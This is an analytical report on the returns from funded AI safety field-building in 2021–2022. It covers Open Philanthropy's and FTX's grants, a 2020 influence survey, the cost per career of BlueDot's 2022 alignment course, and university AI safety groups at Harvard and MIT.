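# Returns on the 2021 to 2022 surge of funded AI safety community building

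## What was funded in 2021 and 2022, and how a return is counted

AI safety is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. Part of that growth came from programmes designed to produce it. Community building, or field-building, aims to increase the number or quality of people working on a problem, rather than working on the problem directly. Spending on recruitment, training and support is called meta spending, while direct spending funds research or policy work.

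In 2021 and 2022 a few philanthropic funders sharply increased their meta spending. They came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Much of the money sat in budgets labelled "longtermist", after the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Those budgets covered risks from AI and engineered pandemics, as well as the growth of the movement itself. The funders reasoned that good projects lacked suitable people more than they lacked money, and they looked for many of those people at universities.

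### The funders and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was the largest of them. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One of its teams gave grants for AI research and policy. A separate team worked "at one level of indirection", according to its recruitment page, *Longtermist EA Movement-Building Team*. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, its head, Claire Zabel, put its commitments at about $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. The team supported established organisations and ran open calls for people seeking scholarships, early-career funding or money to develop a course. Her colleague Eli Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*, reported that one call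 received 94 applications in about a year, funded 25 of them and paid out more than $5 million.

The FTX Future Fund was a new funder, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could give as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, *Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of that was unrelated to students, but it included $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for high school students, up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer study or research, mainly on AI safety.

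Two smaller organisations worked more directly with universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main support organisation, kept a list of 17 "focus universities". CEA counted 13 of them with a paid organizer in the 2021–22 academic year, up from six the year before. It offered graduates at least two years' employment as "Campus Specialists" and offered internships to current students. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which made grants to projects that support the movement, also paid for university groups. It put its acceptance rate for these groups at just under 85% and Open Philanthropy's at about 68%.

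The money funded student groups, organizer stipends, introductory fellowships and retreats. A student group holds talks, dinners and discussions on one campus, and a grant covers its food, books and rooms. An organizer stipend pays a student or graduate for time spent running the group. An introductory fellowship is a reading and discussion course that lasts several weeks, usually in small groups with a facilitator, and its participants do not hold research posts. A retreat takes students away together for a few days, often with people who already work in the field.

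Replying to a newspaper article about campus AI safety groups, Open Philanthropy staff said that student groups, courses and similar activities made up less than 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars the foundation had spent on AI over eight years, or less than about $25 million. This was a broad count that included EA and existential-risk work.

### Why few budgets separate AI safety from effective altruism

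Campus recruitment for AI safety ran largely through EA groups, in part because they already had organizers, mailing lists and a willing funder. Their introductory fellowships also taught students to compare the world's problems, and AI risk came out near the top, so students who were persuaded could move straight on to a course about AI. The best-known of these courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals, came from the EA group in Cambridge, and in 2022 most of the university groups that taught it or something like it were EA groups. Recruitment aimed only at AI safety was still a minor activity. In March 2022 Zabel listed it among the things her team might spend tens of millions of dollars more on, if it found the right people.

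The FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy accounts do not separate the cost of recruiting people into AI safety from other spending. By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had booked $34 million under "Effective Altruism" and $20 million under "Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, the grant record of its main programme for student groups, gives a single sum of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024, which covers organizers of groups on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or specific causes. Rose (2024) explained in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that almost all of the programme's money outside the EA groups went to AI safety groups, but he did not say how much went to EA groups and how much to AI safety groups.

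Which spending to count toward the cost per AI safety recruit is largely a matter of judgment. Counting an EA group's whole budget overstates the cost, because the group also sent members into animal welfare or global health, but counting only the AI course leaves out what the group spent to find the students.

### Dates, 2021 to 2025

- Around August 2021: Open Philanthropy opens its call for outreach and community-building projects.
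- Late February 2022: the FTX Future Fund launches.
- Mid-2022: Open Philanthropy starts its own fellowship for group organizers, in place of a CEA programme. Bergal and Zabel open it to groups on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality and related topics at any university.
- August 2022: the EA Infrastructure Fund stops taking applications from most university groups and sends them to Open Philanthropy and CEA. Retreats that span several universities remain eligible.
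- November 2022: FTX fails. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 10 December 2024: Open Philanthropy announces that from the new year EA groups must apply to CEA, and that it will end stipends for undergraduates. It keeps the AI safety groups.
- 22 July 2025: Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety student groups, takes over the funding of most of them, as Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, announced.

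Open Philanthropy's staff deny that the last two entries show the funder abandoning a poor investment, although they look that way. Rose wrote that student groups take an unusual amount of attention to fund well and that the 2024 changes did not reflect a lower opinion of them. Open Philanthropy repeated the point when it handed over to Kairos.

### From people reached to work done

To find out what a programme achieved, a grantmaker has to track how many people join, how many finish, and how many take a job in AI safety research or policy, with the number falling at each step. Some of those people would have taken such a job anyway. Subtracting them leaves the counterfactual return, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the programme. The value of the work done by the remaining people also varies widely.

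Take an invented course that costs $200,000.

| Link in the chain | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| People who enrol | 400 | $500 |
| People who finish | 200 | $1,000 |
| People who take a research or policy job | 20 | $10,000 |
| People who would not have taken one otherwise | 5 | $40,000 |
| The same five, measured in average researchers | 2 | $100,000 |

The course costs $500 or $100,000 per result, depending on what counts as a result. An organizer can count the results in the first three rows, but the last two rows require judgement. If ten people owe their jobs to the course instead of five, the cost in the fourth row halves, and a list of alumni and their employers doesn't show which number is right. The table also leaves out the recruits' later salaries, which somebody has to pay before any research appears. A comparison between recruitment and a research grant has to include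 those salaries.

Published figures measure results at different stages. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judged its Campus Specialists by how many students became "highly engaged", meaning that they understood EA's principles, reasoned well and were acting on those principles, for instance in their career plans. Its benchmark was eight such students a year for each specialist. Becoming highly engaged falls somewhere between finishing a course and taking a job.

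80,000 Hours also estimates how many careers its best example, BlueDot Impact, has caused. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is right (1,000 minus 1,000/1.1 is about 91), but the estimate depends on the 10%, which is a guess that 80,000 Hours presents as cautious. At 1% the answer is ten careers, and at 50% it is about 330.

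Open Philanthropy instead started with people already doing work that its advisers thought promising, and asked what had helped them get there. Enough of them named projects the team had funded, some without prompting, for Zabel to conclude that the grants were working. 80,000 Hours cites an Open Philanthropy survey of several hundred people in AI safety, in which over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Starting with people in good jobs deals well with quality, the hardest link. But it reveals little about cost, because it misses everyone who took part and then did something else. Calling a project "one of the most important factors" is also a weaker claim than "I would not be here otherwise".

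### What alumni figures leave open

A programme that takes one applicant in ten will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing, because it admits people who would have done well anyway. Evaluators can reduce this selection effect by comparing the last people admitted with those who narrowly missed a place, or, more cleanly, by drawing lots among qualified applicants. One of these funders, the FTX Future Fund, used randomisation in part to decide who entered which version of its regranting scheme, which let outsiders direct some of its money.

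Non-response is another common problem. Organizers learn what became of their alumni by writing to them, and people with good news are more likely to reply. Suppose that half of the 200 people who finished the invented course answer a survey, including 15 of the 20 with safety jobs. Scaling the answers up to the whole class gives 30 jobs at about $6,700 each, while counting only the reported jobs gives 15 at about $13,300 each. The true figure is 20 jobs at $10,000 each. The two estimates differ by a factor of two at a 50% response rate, and the gap widens as fewer people answer.

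A course can also bring a career forward without causing it. Fifteen of the 20 people in the example would have entered the field anyway. If ten of them entered a year sooner because of the course, that adds ten years of work. The five whose careers the course caused will supply 100 years if each works for 20, so the earlier starts add 10%. If only work done in the next five years matters, because powerful AI will arrive by then, the five supply 25 years and the same ten extra years add 40%. Two funders with identical data can therefore value a programme differently because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tries to handle this with a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which discounts work that comes later or matters less.

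### ChatGPT

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most of the public to large language models, on 30 November. Money for recruitment fell and interest in AI rose within the same three weeks, which is the largest confounder in any account of the period.

The growth of interest in AI safety in 2023 complicates the counterfactual link between a course and a later career. A student who took a course in the spring of 2022 and had a safety job by 2024 might well have found the subject alone in 2023, when it was widely discussed. In that case the course only brought the career forward by a year or so. The field also had more jobs to offer as it grew after 2022, so alumni of almost any earlier programme would have had a better chance of getting one. However, people who trained before the rush were available to teach and manage those who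 came with it, which raises the return on the earlier programmes.

80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to language models and doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. That may be right, but 80,000 Hours is a field-building organisation and a grantee of Open Philanthropy, and its worked example starts by assuming an effect.

Comparing outcomes before and after the end of 2022 gives little evidence about the return on these grants. If applications to AI safety programmes rose in 2023 while grants fell, the grants may have been unnecessary, or interest generated by ChatGPT may have masked the harm from cutting them. Better evidence comes from comparing people with and without a programme over the same months, such as accepted and rejected applicants to one course, or students at two similar universities, only one of which had a group.

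## Open Philanthropy's decision to spend faster

Zabel gave the fullest public explanation of why the recruitment money rose in an update published on 10 March 2022. Her team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020, $60 million in 2021, and more than $65 million in the first ten weeks of 2022. The 2022 figure includes a few unusually large grants and a small amount for other people to regrant, which had not yet reached a project. Zabel ran the portfolio with three colleagues, and she thought they could double it several more times if she hired more good grantmakers.

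These totals cover all longtermist community building, not just AI safety recruitment. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, listed some of the 2022 grants in this area, which went to 80,000 Hours, translations of EA writing, the magazine *Asterisk* and BlueDot, whose courses covered several subjects.

### The 2020 survey

Zabel had grown more confident in her team's earlier grants, partly because she knew the grantees better. She wrote that an evaluator learns much less from the fifth evaluation of an organisation than from the first. She also relied on research, some of it unpublished. The main published piece was a survey that she and Eli Rose ran between September and November 2020. Rose (2021) reported the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*.

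Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building to nominate people whose careers had come to look unusually valuable since mid-2017. As a guideline, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the nominee from being shut out of the field. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people and offered each $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours. According to Rose, 217 replied, or about 90%, so non-response hardly matters. The choice of whom to invite matters much more. Some advisers worked at organisations listed on the questionnaire, and 61% of respondents had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities.

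Respondents first wrote freely about what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked their top four factors. Rose counted how often each programme appeared among these top factors, and how many people mentioned it at all. Respondents then rated how much each of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points", giving 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative numbers for harm. Advisers also weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career.

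Among the 34 items, organisations received 60% to 70% of the credit, books and other writing 20% to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10% to 20%. The rankings depended on how Rose and Zabel asked the question. Local and student EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents wrote freely, but fourth or seventh when they answered from the list. Open Philanthropy was 13th or 15th in the free answers and first or second in the answers from the list. Rose suspected that some people who see an organisation's name say whether they like it rather than whether it helped them. He recommended giving the four scores about equal weight.

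For the local groups, Open Philanthropy also split the impact points among the 66 that respondents had named:

| Type of group | Share of all group points | Share after weighting by career value |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

This could be a reason for funders to concentrate on a few campuses, although the groups at those four universities were also among the oldest. A fair number of the respondents who credited a group had founded or organised it. This somewhat supports paying organisers, but people who start a group are usually keen already, and their answers are weak evidence of what ordinary members gained.

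### People who did not arrive

Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories". If 30 respondents credited one student group with helping them, its score would be the same whether it had reached 300 students or 3,000. If the group had also put off 50 capable students, none of them would have been on the invitation list. Open Philanthropy also did not adjust the scores for a programme's size or cost.

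Some grantees started with their own programs and counted the results. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2020) estimated that ten of its 2019 grants to local groups had produced 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and three strong ones. CEA was judging its own grants, but this kind of count at least includes the groups that achieved little.

Another problem is that the survey is evidence about an earlier and smaller set of programmes. Respondents had first heard of EA in 2015 on average, and Rose thought most of the influences they recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before Open Philanthropy's outreach call and its fellowship for organizers. In those years, recruiters may have been reaching the people who were easiest to interest.

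The same gap affects the case for recruiting younger people. Respondents had first heard of EA at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age. Rose considered this a meaningful reason to favour high school outreach, even allowing for people misremembering their younger selves as more sympathetic than they were. Zabel's update included plans for more work with high school students. But people who come to like a set of ideas often wish they had found them sooner, and the survey could not identify the 16-year-olds who would have lost interest.

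### Counting hours instead of dollars

Zabel argued that the shortage of suitable people had worsened because money was growing faster than their number. The earlier grants had worked, so she expected similar ones to comfortably clear the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Closer checking would seldom change the decision. Projects that had once looked too expensive might now clear the bar too. The remaining limit was the time grantmakers had to find or create things to fund, so her team spent less of it on evaluation and more on designing open calls, such as those for scholarships and course development. She began to judge these calls mainly by how much good work they produced per hour of committed people's time, which she called "time-effectiveness", and less by how much they produced per dollar.

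As an example, Zabel compared scholarships with the career advice that 80,000 Hours gives. Advice takes a moderate amount of money and many hours of an adviser's time for each person who changes career, while a scholarship takes much more money and few hours. If advice takes $10,000 and 100 hours per career change, and a scholarship takes $50,000 and 20 hours, the scholarship saves 80 hours for an extra $40,000. It is then the better choice if an hour is worth more than $500. Zabel wrote that she would ideally have had an exchange rate between hours and dollars that she trusted. Without one, she assumed that hours would usually matter more.

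Zabel told a reader that the new measure did not necessarily change which grants she approved. Many of the scholarships would have qualified on cost alone, because 80,000 Hours could not use much more money for advising. The change mostly affected what her staff aimed for and what they chose to work on.

### Testing the premises

In *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), Ben Todd guessed that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, and that this sum had grown about 37% a year since 2015. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for about $22.5 billion of the total, and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion. Todd estimated that the number of committed people had recently grown 10% to 20% a year. He warned that the $46 billion figure could easily be wrong by $10 billion and that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash.

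FTX failed eight months after Zabel's update, and Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Todd's illustrative figures for 2015 were $10 billion and 2,500 people, or $4 million per person. His 2021 estimates come to about $6.2 million for each of 7,400 active members. Removing FTX and halving the Moskovitz and Tuna share reduces the 2021 total to about $18 billion, or about $2.5 million per member. These rough numbers suggest that by the end of 2022 the movement had less money per person than when Todd first argued that it had too much. In the scholarship example, that lowers the value of an hour and favours the cheaper option.

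Zabel could not have foreseen the failure of FTX, but she built a spending plan on an estimate that its author had called extremely volatile. Her team was slow to adjust. In August 2022, after a fall in the stock market had already led Open Philanthropy to raise its bar for global health grants, Rose still expected a shortage of good applications, rather than of money, to limit the outreach programme for the foreseeable future.

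The shortage was mainly of particular kinds of people. Todd listed researchers with ideas for large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could judge them. He estimated that there were perhaps 240 supporting roles a year for about 1,000 people starting out, and the number of roles depended on how many leaders there were to create them. Zabel also saw many more applicants than jobs, although employers competed hard for the strongest. Rose estimated that two to four years passed between a person's first contact with EA and when an adviser might recommend them. A student recruited in 2022 would therefore do little to relieve the shortage before 2024, and an experienced person would have to spend time training them in the meantime.

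Zabel's review of her past grants was favourable, though it showed how generously she had been funding. In the comments on her update, she said that grants with mediocre results far outnumbered good grants she had turned down. Big missed opportunities and actively harmful grants were rare and about equally common. Funding too much is a sensible mistake when money is plentiful and unsuccessful grants are mediocre rather than harmful.

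The case for less evaluation depends even more on plentiful money. Zabel believed that the best tenth of her grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even though all of them cleared the bar. A funder that can afford every grant does not need to know which are best until its budget is halved, and by then it may not have collected the records to find out. Zabel argued that grantmakers waste time on borderline cases, where by definition little is at stake, and that further study seldom shows a grant to be excellent or harmful. She is right about the borderline cases, but a funder also learns from evaluation which kinds of programme to repeat. She still hoped to complete research comparing recruitment with direct work, and Open Philanthropy went back to ranking its past grants after FTX failed.

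### Direct work that recruits

Zabel thought good research or policy work could bring people into a field as effectively as meta work. A new idea can open up several smaller questions for other researchers, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who would not start one themselves. Visible progress also persuades newcomers that a problem is tractable. She added that many community builders underestimated how well they needed to understand the problems they were recruiting for, since a clumsy explanation can put off a good candidate.

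The survey gives this some support. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, scored near the top, as did the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. When Rose included conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organisations and 10% for groups and platforms. Personal contacts came first in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey open to anyone, where 38.7% of respondents named them as a major influence and 25.6% named EA groups. Some of those contacts were presumably researchers, so a research grant may pay for recruitment as well as research. A comparison that counts only the grant's papers would then make recruitment grants look better than they are. Zabel said she was unsure whether funders were putting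 too much into training recruiters.

### The risks she named and the test she set

Zabel worried about measurability bias, the tendency to favour grants that come with impressive numbers or credentials. A grantmaker gets more praise for funding large numbers of people or a famous name than for helping a few exceptional people with their specific doubts, though she thought the second slightly more promising. She expected the danger to grow as she hired staff and had to rely more on metrics and less on her own knowledge of each project.

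She also worried about motivated reasoning. She noticed herself flinching from the view that AI will very probably end in catastrophe and that most existing safety research has little hope of preventing it. If that view is correct, someone in her position can do much less good, so she had a motive to underrate it. Recruitment would also be less valuable, since many recruits would join research programmes that were unlikely to work. Outside evaluation is a common remedy for motivated reasoning, but her team was doing less evaluation of any kind.

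Most of the mistakes Zabel listed were the opposite of overspending. She had hired too slowly, asked grantees for too much information and not pushed hard enough for promising grants with little evidence behind them. Two months later, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found EA, took a similar view in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He warned against wasteful and harmful spending, but thought that a lack of ambition might be the more likely failure. He thanked Zabel, among others, for comments, so their views are not independent.

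New meta projects were starting much faster than a few years earlier, and Zabel wanted to see early signs within a year or two that the EA and longtermist community was growing faster in response. Without them, she would be "a lot more pessimistic about the value of much of our work". Growth had been disappointing for some time. *Why hasn’t effective altruism grown since 2015?* used Google search data to argue that interest had peaked in 2017 and then fallen, even though several organisations had been paying for growth for years.

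Few funders commit themselves in advance to a test like this, but Zabel named neither a measure nor a threshold. Todd's estimates of recent annual growth in committed members had ranged from 0% to 30%, so a rise from 14% to 20% would have been hard to detect. Rose had found a delay of two to four years, so many people recruited with the new money would not show up as committed by the deadline. Zabel's test also concerned EA and longtermism, and AI safety could grow without them. Interest in AI safety did rise before March 2024, but ChatGPT had come out by then, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the spending.

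## The 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment course

BlueDot Impact, one of the 2022 grantees that Berger listed, grew out of a course in Cambridge, England. Two years after the 2022 round, the course's organizers checked what participants were doing. Zabel had wanted early signs of growth but had not chosen a measure, while this course has both a count and a cost.

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Much of the worry about AGI concerns alignment, which means getting such a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The course began because newcomers to the AI safety discussion group in Cambridge would come, fail to follow the papers and not return. Richard Ngo, a PhD student who had worked on safety at DeepMind, offered to put the basic readings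 in order, and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge ran the programme. Ten leaders of local groups tried it in early 2021. When Erwan opened it to anyone online that summer, he expected about 50 applications and received more than 250.

Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran the next round from January to March 2022. They received 450 applications, made 342 offers and spent roughly £440 per student, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*.

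### What a week involved

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) set out the format. Participants joined groups of four to six people with about the same knowledge of machine learning. Each week they spent around two hours on readings and one exercise, then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first three weeks covered what AGI might be, why a system trained by reward could end up with goals nobody intended, and how that could lead to catastrophe. The next three covered technical proposals, such as learning from human feedback and studying the inner workings of neural networks. The seventh covered governance, and participants then had several weeks for their own projects.

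The course took about 25 hours before the project, not counting an optional opening week on the basics of machine learning. Ngo did not aim to teach programming or practical machine learning, so anyone who later took a technical job must have learned those skills elsewhere. The course could give people an overview of the field, some contacts and a reason to continue.

The organizers recorded very little of what happened in those hours. BlueDot Impact later admitted that in 2022 it had "no idea" whether people were doing the readings or who attended each session. Facilitators could report attendance on a form, but mostly didn't. In the summer 2021 round, about 120 of 168 participants came to at least three quarters of the discussions. If the 2022 group behaved similarly, around 100 of the 342 missed more than a quarter of them.

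BlueDot calculated its success rate from all 342 people, including dropouts. That was a good choice, because excluding the dropouts would have raised the rate. But without attendance records, nobody can check whether people who came every week did better than people who came once, and some of the people who later succeeded may have barely taken the course.

### The count in 2024

BlueDot Impact published Erwan's results on 20 May 2024. The organizers reread the application forms, which included a CV or LinkedIn profile, past experience in AI safety and career plans, and judged that 18 people, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they applied. To see how many were working on it after the course, they searched alumni's LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 alumni were working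 on it roughly full time, an increase of 105.

The organizers divided the 105 people by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had planned a different career or had no career plans, and the organizers believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work in the field and had a rough idea of how to get there. BlueDot Impact concluded from their survey answers that the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it did not estimate how much sooner.

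BlueDot reported the 123 as 37% of 342, but the correct figure is 36%. BlueDot did not explain the discrepancy, which does not affect the argument. A total of 329 to 336 would give 37%, so the organizers may have left out a few people they could not trace, or they may have revised the count and kept the old percentage. BlueDot also first said the rise was in people "having an impact", but changed this to "working on AI safety" after a reader pointed out that the two are different.

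The count could be too low or too high. It would miss alumni who had no public profile and ignored the survey, and BlueDot did not publish a response rate. But "signs of AI safety-motivated work" is a loose test, and the people applying it had run the course. They also had a reason to want a high number. Three weeks later, Erwan published a *Case for Support* covering 2024 to 2026.

### Cost per result

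At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000.

| What counts as a result | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of a place | 342 | £440 |
| Alumnus working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| Increase since the start of the course | 105 | £1,430 |
| Person with no earlier plan to enter the field | 20 | £7,520 |

The last row is the closest to a counterfactual return, but it is slightly too favourable. BlueDot credits the course with "most of" the 20 people in its analysis, but with all of them in its conclusion. If "most" means 11 to 19 people, the cost is between £7,900 and £13,700 for each of them.

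The £150,000 may also exclude facilitators' pay. In *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organizers offered facilitators £800 each. Ngo estimated the work at two to three hours a week for eight weeks, which makes the pay £33 to £50 an hour. With five students to a group, 342 students need about 68 groups, and the facilitators would cost about £55,000, or £160 per student. The £440 per student could include this, but BlueDot did not itemise its costs. If it doesn't, the total rises to about £205,000 and the cost for each of the 20 to about £10,300.

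Zabel would have cared more about the facilitators' hours than their pay. Sixty-eight groups take 1,100 to 1,600 hours of facilitators' time, or 55 to 80 hours for each of the 20, and the facilitators already knew the field. BlueDot Impact had too few of them. It sent last-minute messages to its contacts asking for more, and called the shortage a significant barrier to growth.

Counting only the 20 new entrants leaves out any benefit to the other 85. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work, and a year earlier would make that 85 years. The 20 would supply 100 years of work over five years if they all stayed, so for a funder who cares mainly about the next five years, the earlier starts could be worth anywhere from a fifth as much as the new entrants to nearly as much. Some of the 85 might also have given up without the course,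 and the 10% allowance that 80,000 Hours used for BlueDot's alumni would add about eight people. The £7,500 figure is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, provided the organizers were right about the 20.

### Who would have come anyway

The case that the course redirected these 20 people depends on what they wrote in their applications. But someone who signs up for eight weeks of reading about AI safety is already unusually interested in it, even with no plan to work on it. Some of the 20 might have changed direction after ChatGPT without the course. They were also answering a survey from people who had taught them for free, which may have made their answers more favorable.

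Many participants in the summer 2021 round already thought they would probably enter the field. In a questionnaire at the end of the course, respondents put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68% on average, and recalled that it had been 57.5% beforehand. Only 83 of the 168 answered, and people who enjoy a course tend to remember being less keen before it. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic", and concluded that an organizer could never know what participants would have done without the course.

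That is too pessimistic, because BlueDot's estimate can be tested. If the course caused 20 of the 123 careers, the other 103 people, or 30% of the 342 who took it, would have been in the field anyway. About 30% of a similar group who did not take the course should then be working on AI safety by 2024, compared with 36% of those who did.

BlueDot had two possible comparison groups for the alumni. The first is the 108 applicants who received no offer, whose CVs it already had. They were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect, although the shortage of facilitators may have kept out some good applicants. The second is people who declined an offer or never turned up. They had passed the same selection but may have been busier or less interested, which would also overstate the effect. If either group had entered the field at nearly the same rate as the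 alumni, the course's effect would have to be small.

Neither comparison could confirm the estimate of 20. With groups of 342 and 108 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, which is larger than the predicted difference of six. Detecting a six-point difference reliably takes roughly 1,000 people in each group, so the 2022 data could only rule out or suggest a large effect.

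No such comparison seems to have appeared for this or any similar course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected, by whether they were working full time on AI safety 18 months later. This can usually be checked online, without a survey.

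One reader, who had helped select participants for another programme, objected that a programme exists mainly for its best few participants, who are far above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find their own way in. That is plausible, but the objection is stronger for the 2022 course than for most. The course accepted 76% of applicants, so its cutoff fell near the bottom of the pool, and studying people close to it would reveal little about the typical alumnus. A lottery for some of the places would have been more informative, and the shortage of facilitators would have given the organizers a fair reason to hold one.

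Funders may know more than they have published. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a mentored research programme, said in reply to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal studies of MATS, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. If it has studied BlueDot this way, outsiders cannot check the findings.

### BlueDot's later courses

The organizers founded BlueDot in August 2022 to work only on the courses. They fixed the record-keeping, and by 2024 participants logged in to each session and ticked off the readings. Teaching Fellows, who each ran five to ten groups as a part-time or full-time job, replaced many of the occasional facilitators. Running a course's logistics took one person three months in 2022, but by 2024 it took about a fifth of one person's time.

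In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67% of participants attended the eighth session. Half submitted a project, up from 17% in February 2023 and 36% in March 2024. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high quality, up from 42% in March, although BlueDot had changed how it recruited judges in between. These are useful measures of whether a course is well run, but Jones wrote that the effect on people's later work was very difficult to measure directly.

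Jones also reported that advertising cost about £228 per accepted applicant on LinkedIn and £345 on Twitter, while the Reddit advertisements produced no accepted applicants. Recruiting a student through advertising therefore cost at least half of the £440 per student that the entire 2022 course cost. The early rounds had recruited largely through the mailing lists of EA and AI safety groups, an audience that other organisations had paid to build, so £440 probably understates the full cost of adding a student.

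BlueDot's later claims about careers are bigger and less detailed. Catalyze Impact's event page, *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, reports more than 5,000 people trained and around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs". The 1,000 probably includes people in other fields, since the page lists biosecurity among the courses. If they all worked in AI safety, they would make up most of the field by 80,000 Hours' count of over a thousand people, unless that count is a large understatement.

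By 2026 BlueDot Impact claimed more than 10,000 alumni and said that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Thomas-Walters criticised this figure for having no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. The figure can't be compared with the 2022 result, which covered two years and counted only work on AI safety.

The programme has also changed. BlueDot now looks for promising participants during a course, introduces them to hiring managers and gives some of them money to start projects, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. These introductions and grants may do more than the reading to help graduates get new jobs, and BlueDot does not say whether the 25% includes people whose work it funds.

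There is also no recent cost to compare with the £440. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists $71 million raised, $12.6 million awarded in grants and more than 10,000 people trained. Dividing the money raised by the number of people trained gives about $7,000 per person, but much of that money may be unspent, and it also pays for grants, in-person programmes and biosecurity courses.

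## University groups at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere

In autumn 2022, students at Harvard and MIT taught an adapted version of Ngo's curriculum in person. BlueDot's participants met online for a few weeks, whereas a campus group can keep in touch with a student until graduation. *AI Safety University Groups* (2022) counted 16 groups that ran substantial AI safety programmes, and its author raised the figure to about 30 that November. Organizers later put the number at about 70.

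### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team began in the spring of 2022, just after Harvard students had spent a full term on broader outreach about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They had run reading groups and weekly dinners and given away copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), by one of the team's founders, gives this outreach much of the credit for what followed, because it left a pool of interested students to invite. Nearly everyone they invited joined. After three months the team had more than 15 active members, almost all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. This is weak evidence of the team's effect, because the founders had used roughly that as their test for admission.

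The autumn term was much larger in scale. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), written jointly by the organizers of both groups, more than 230 people applied for an introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 (46%) were still attending when the update was written. Two smaller fellowships on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants, though one reader suspected that most of these participants were already interested in governance.

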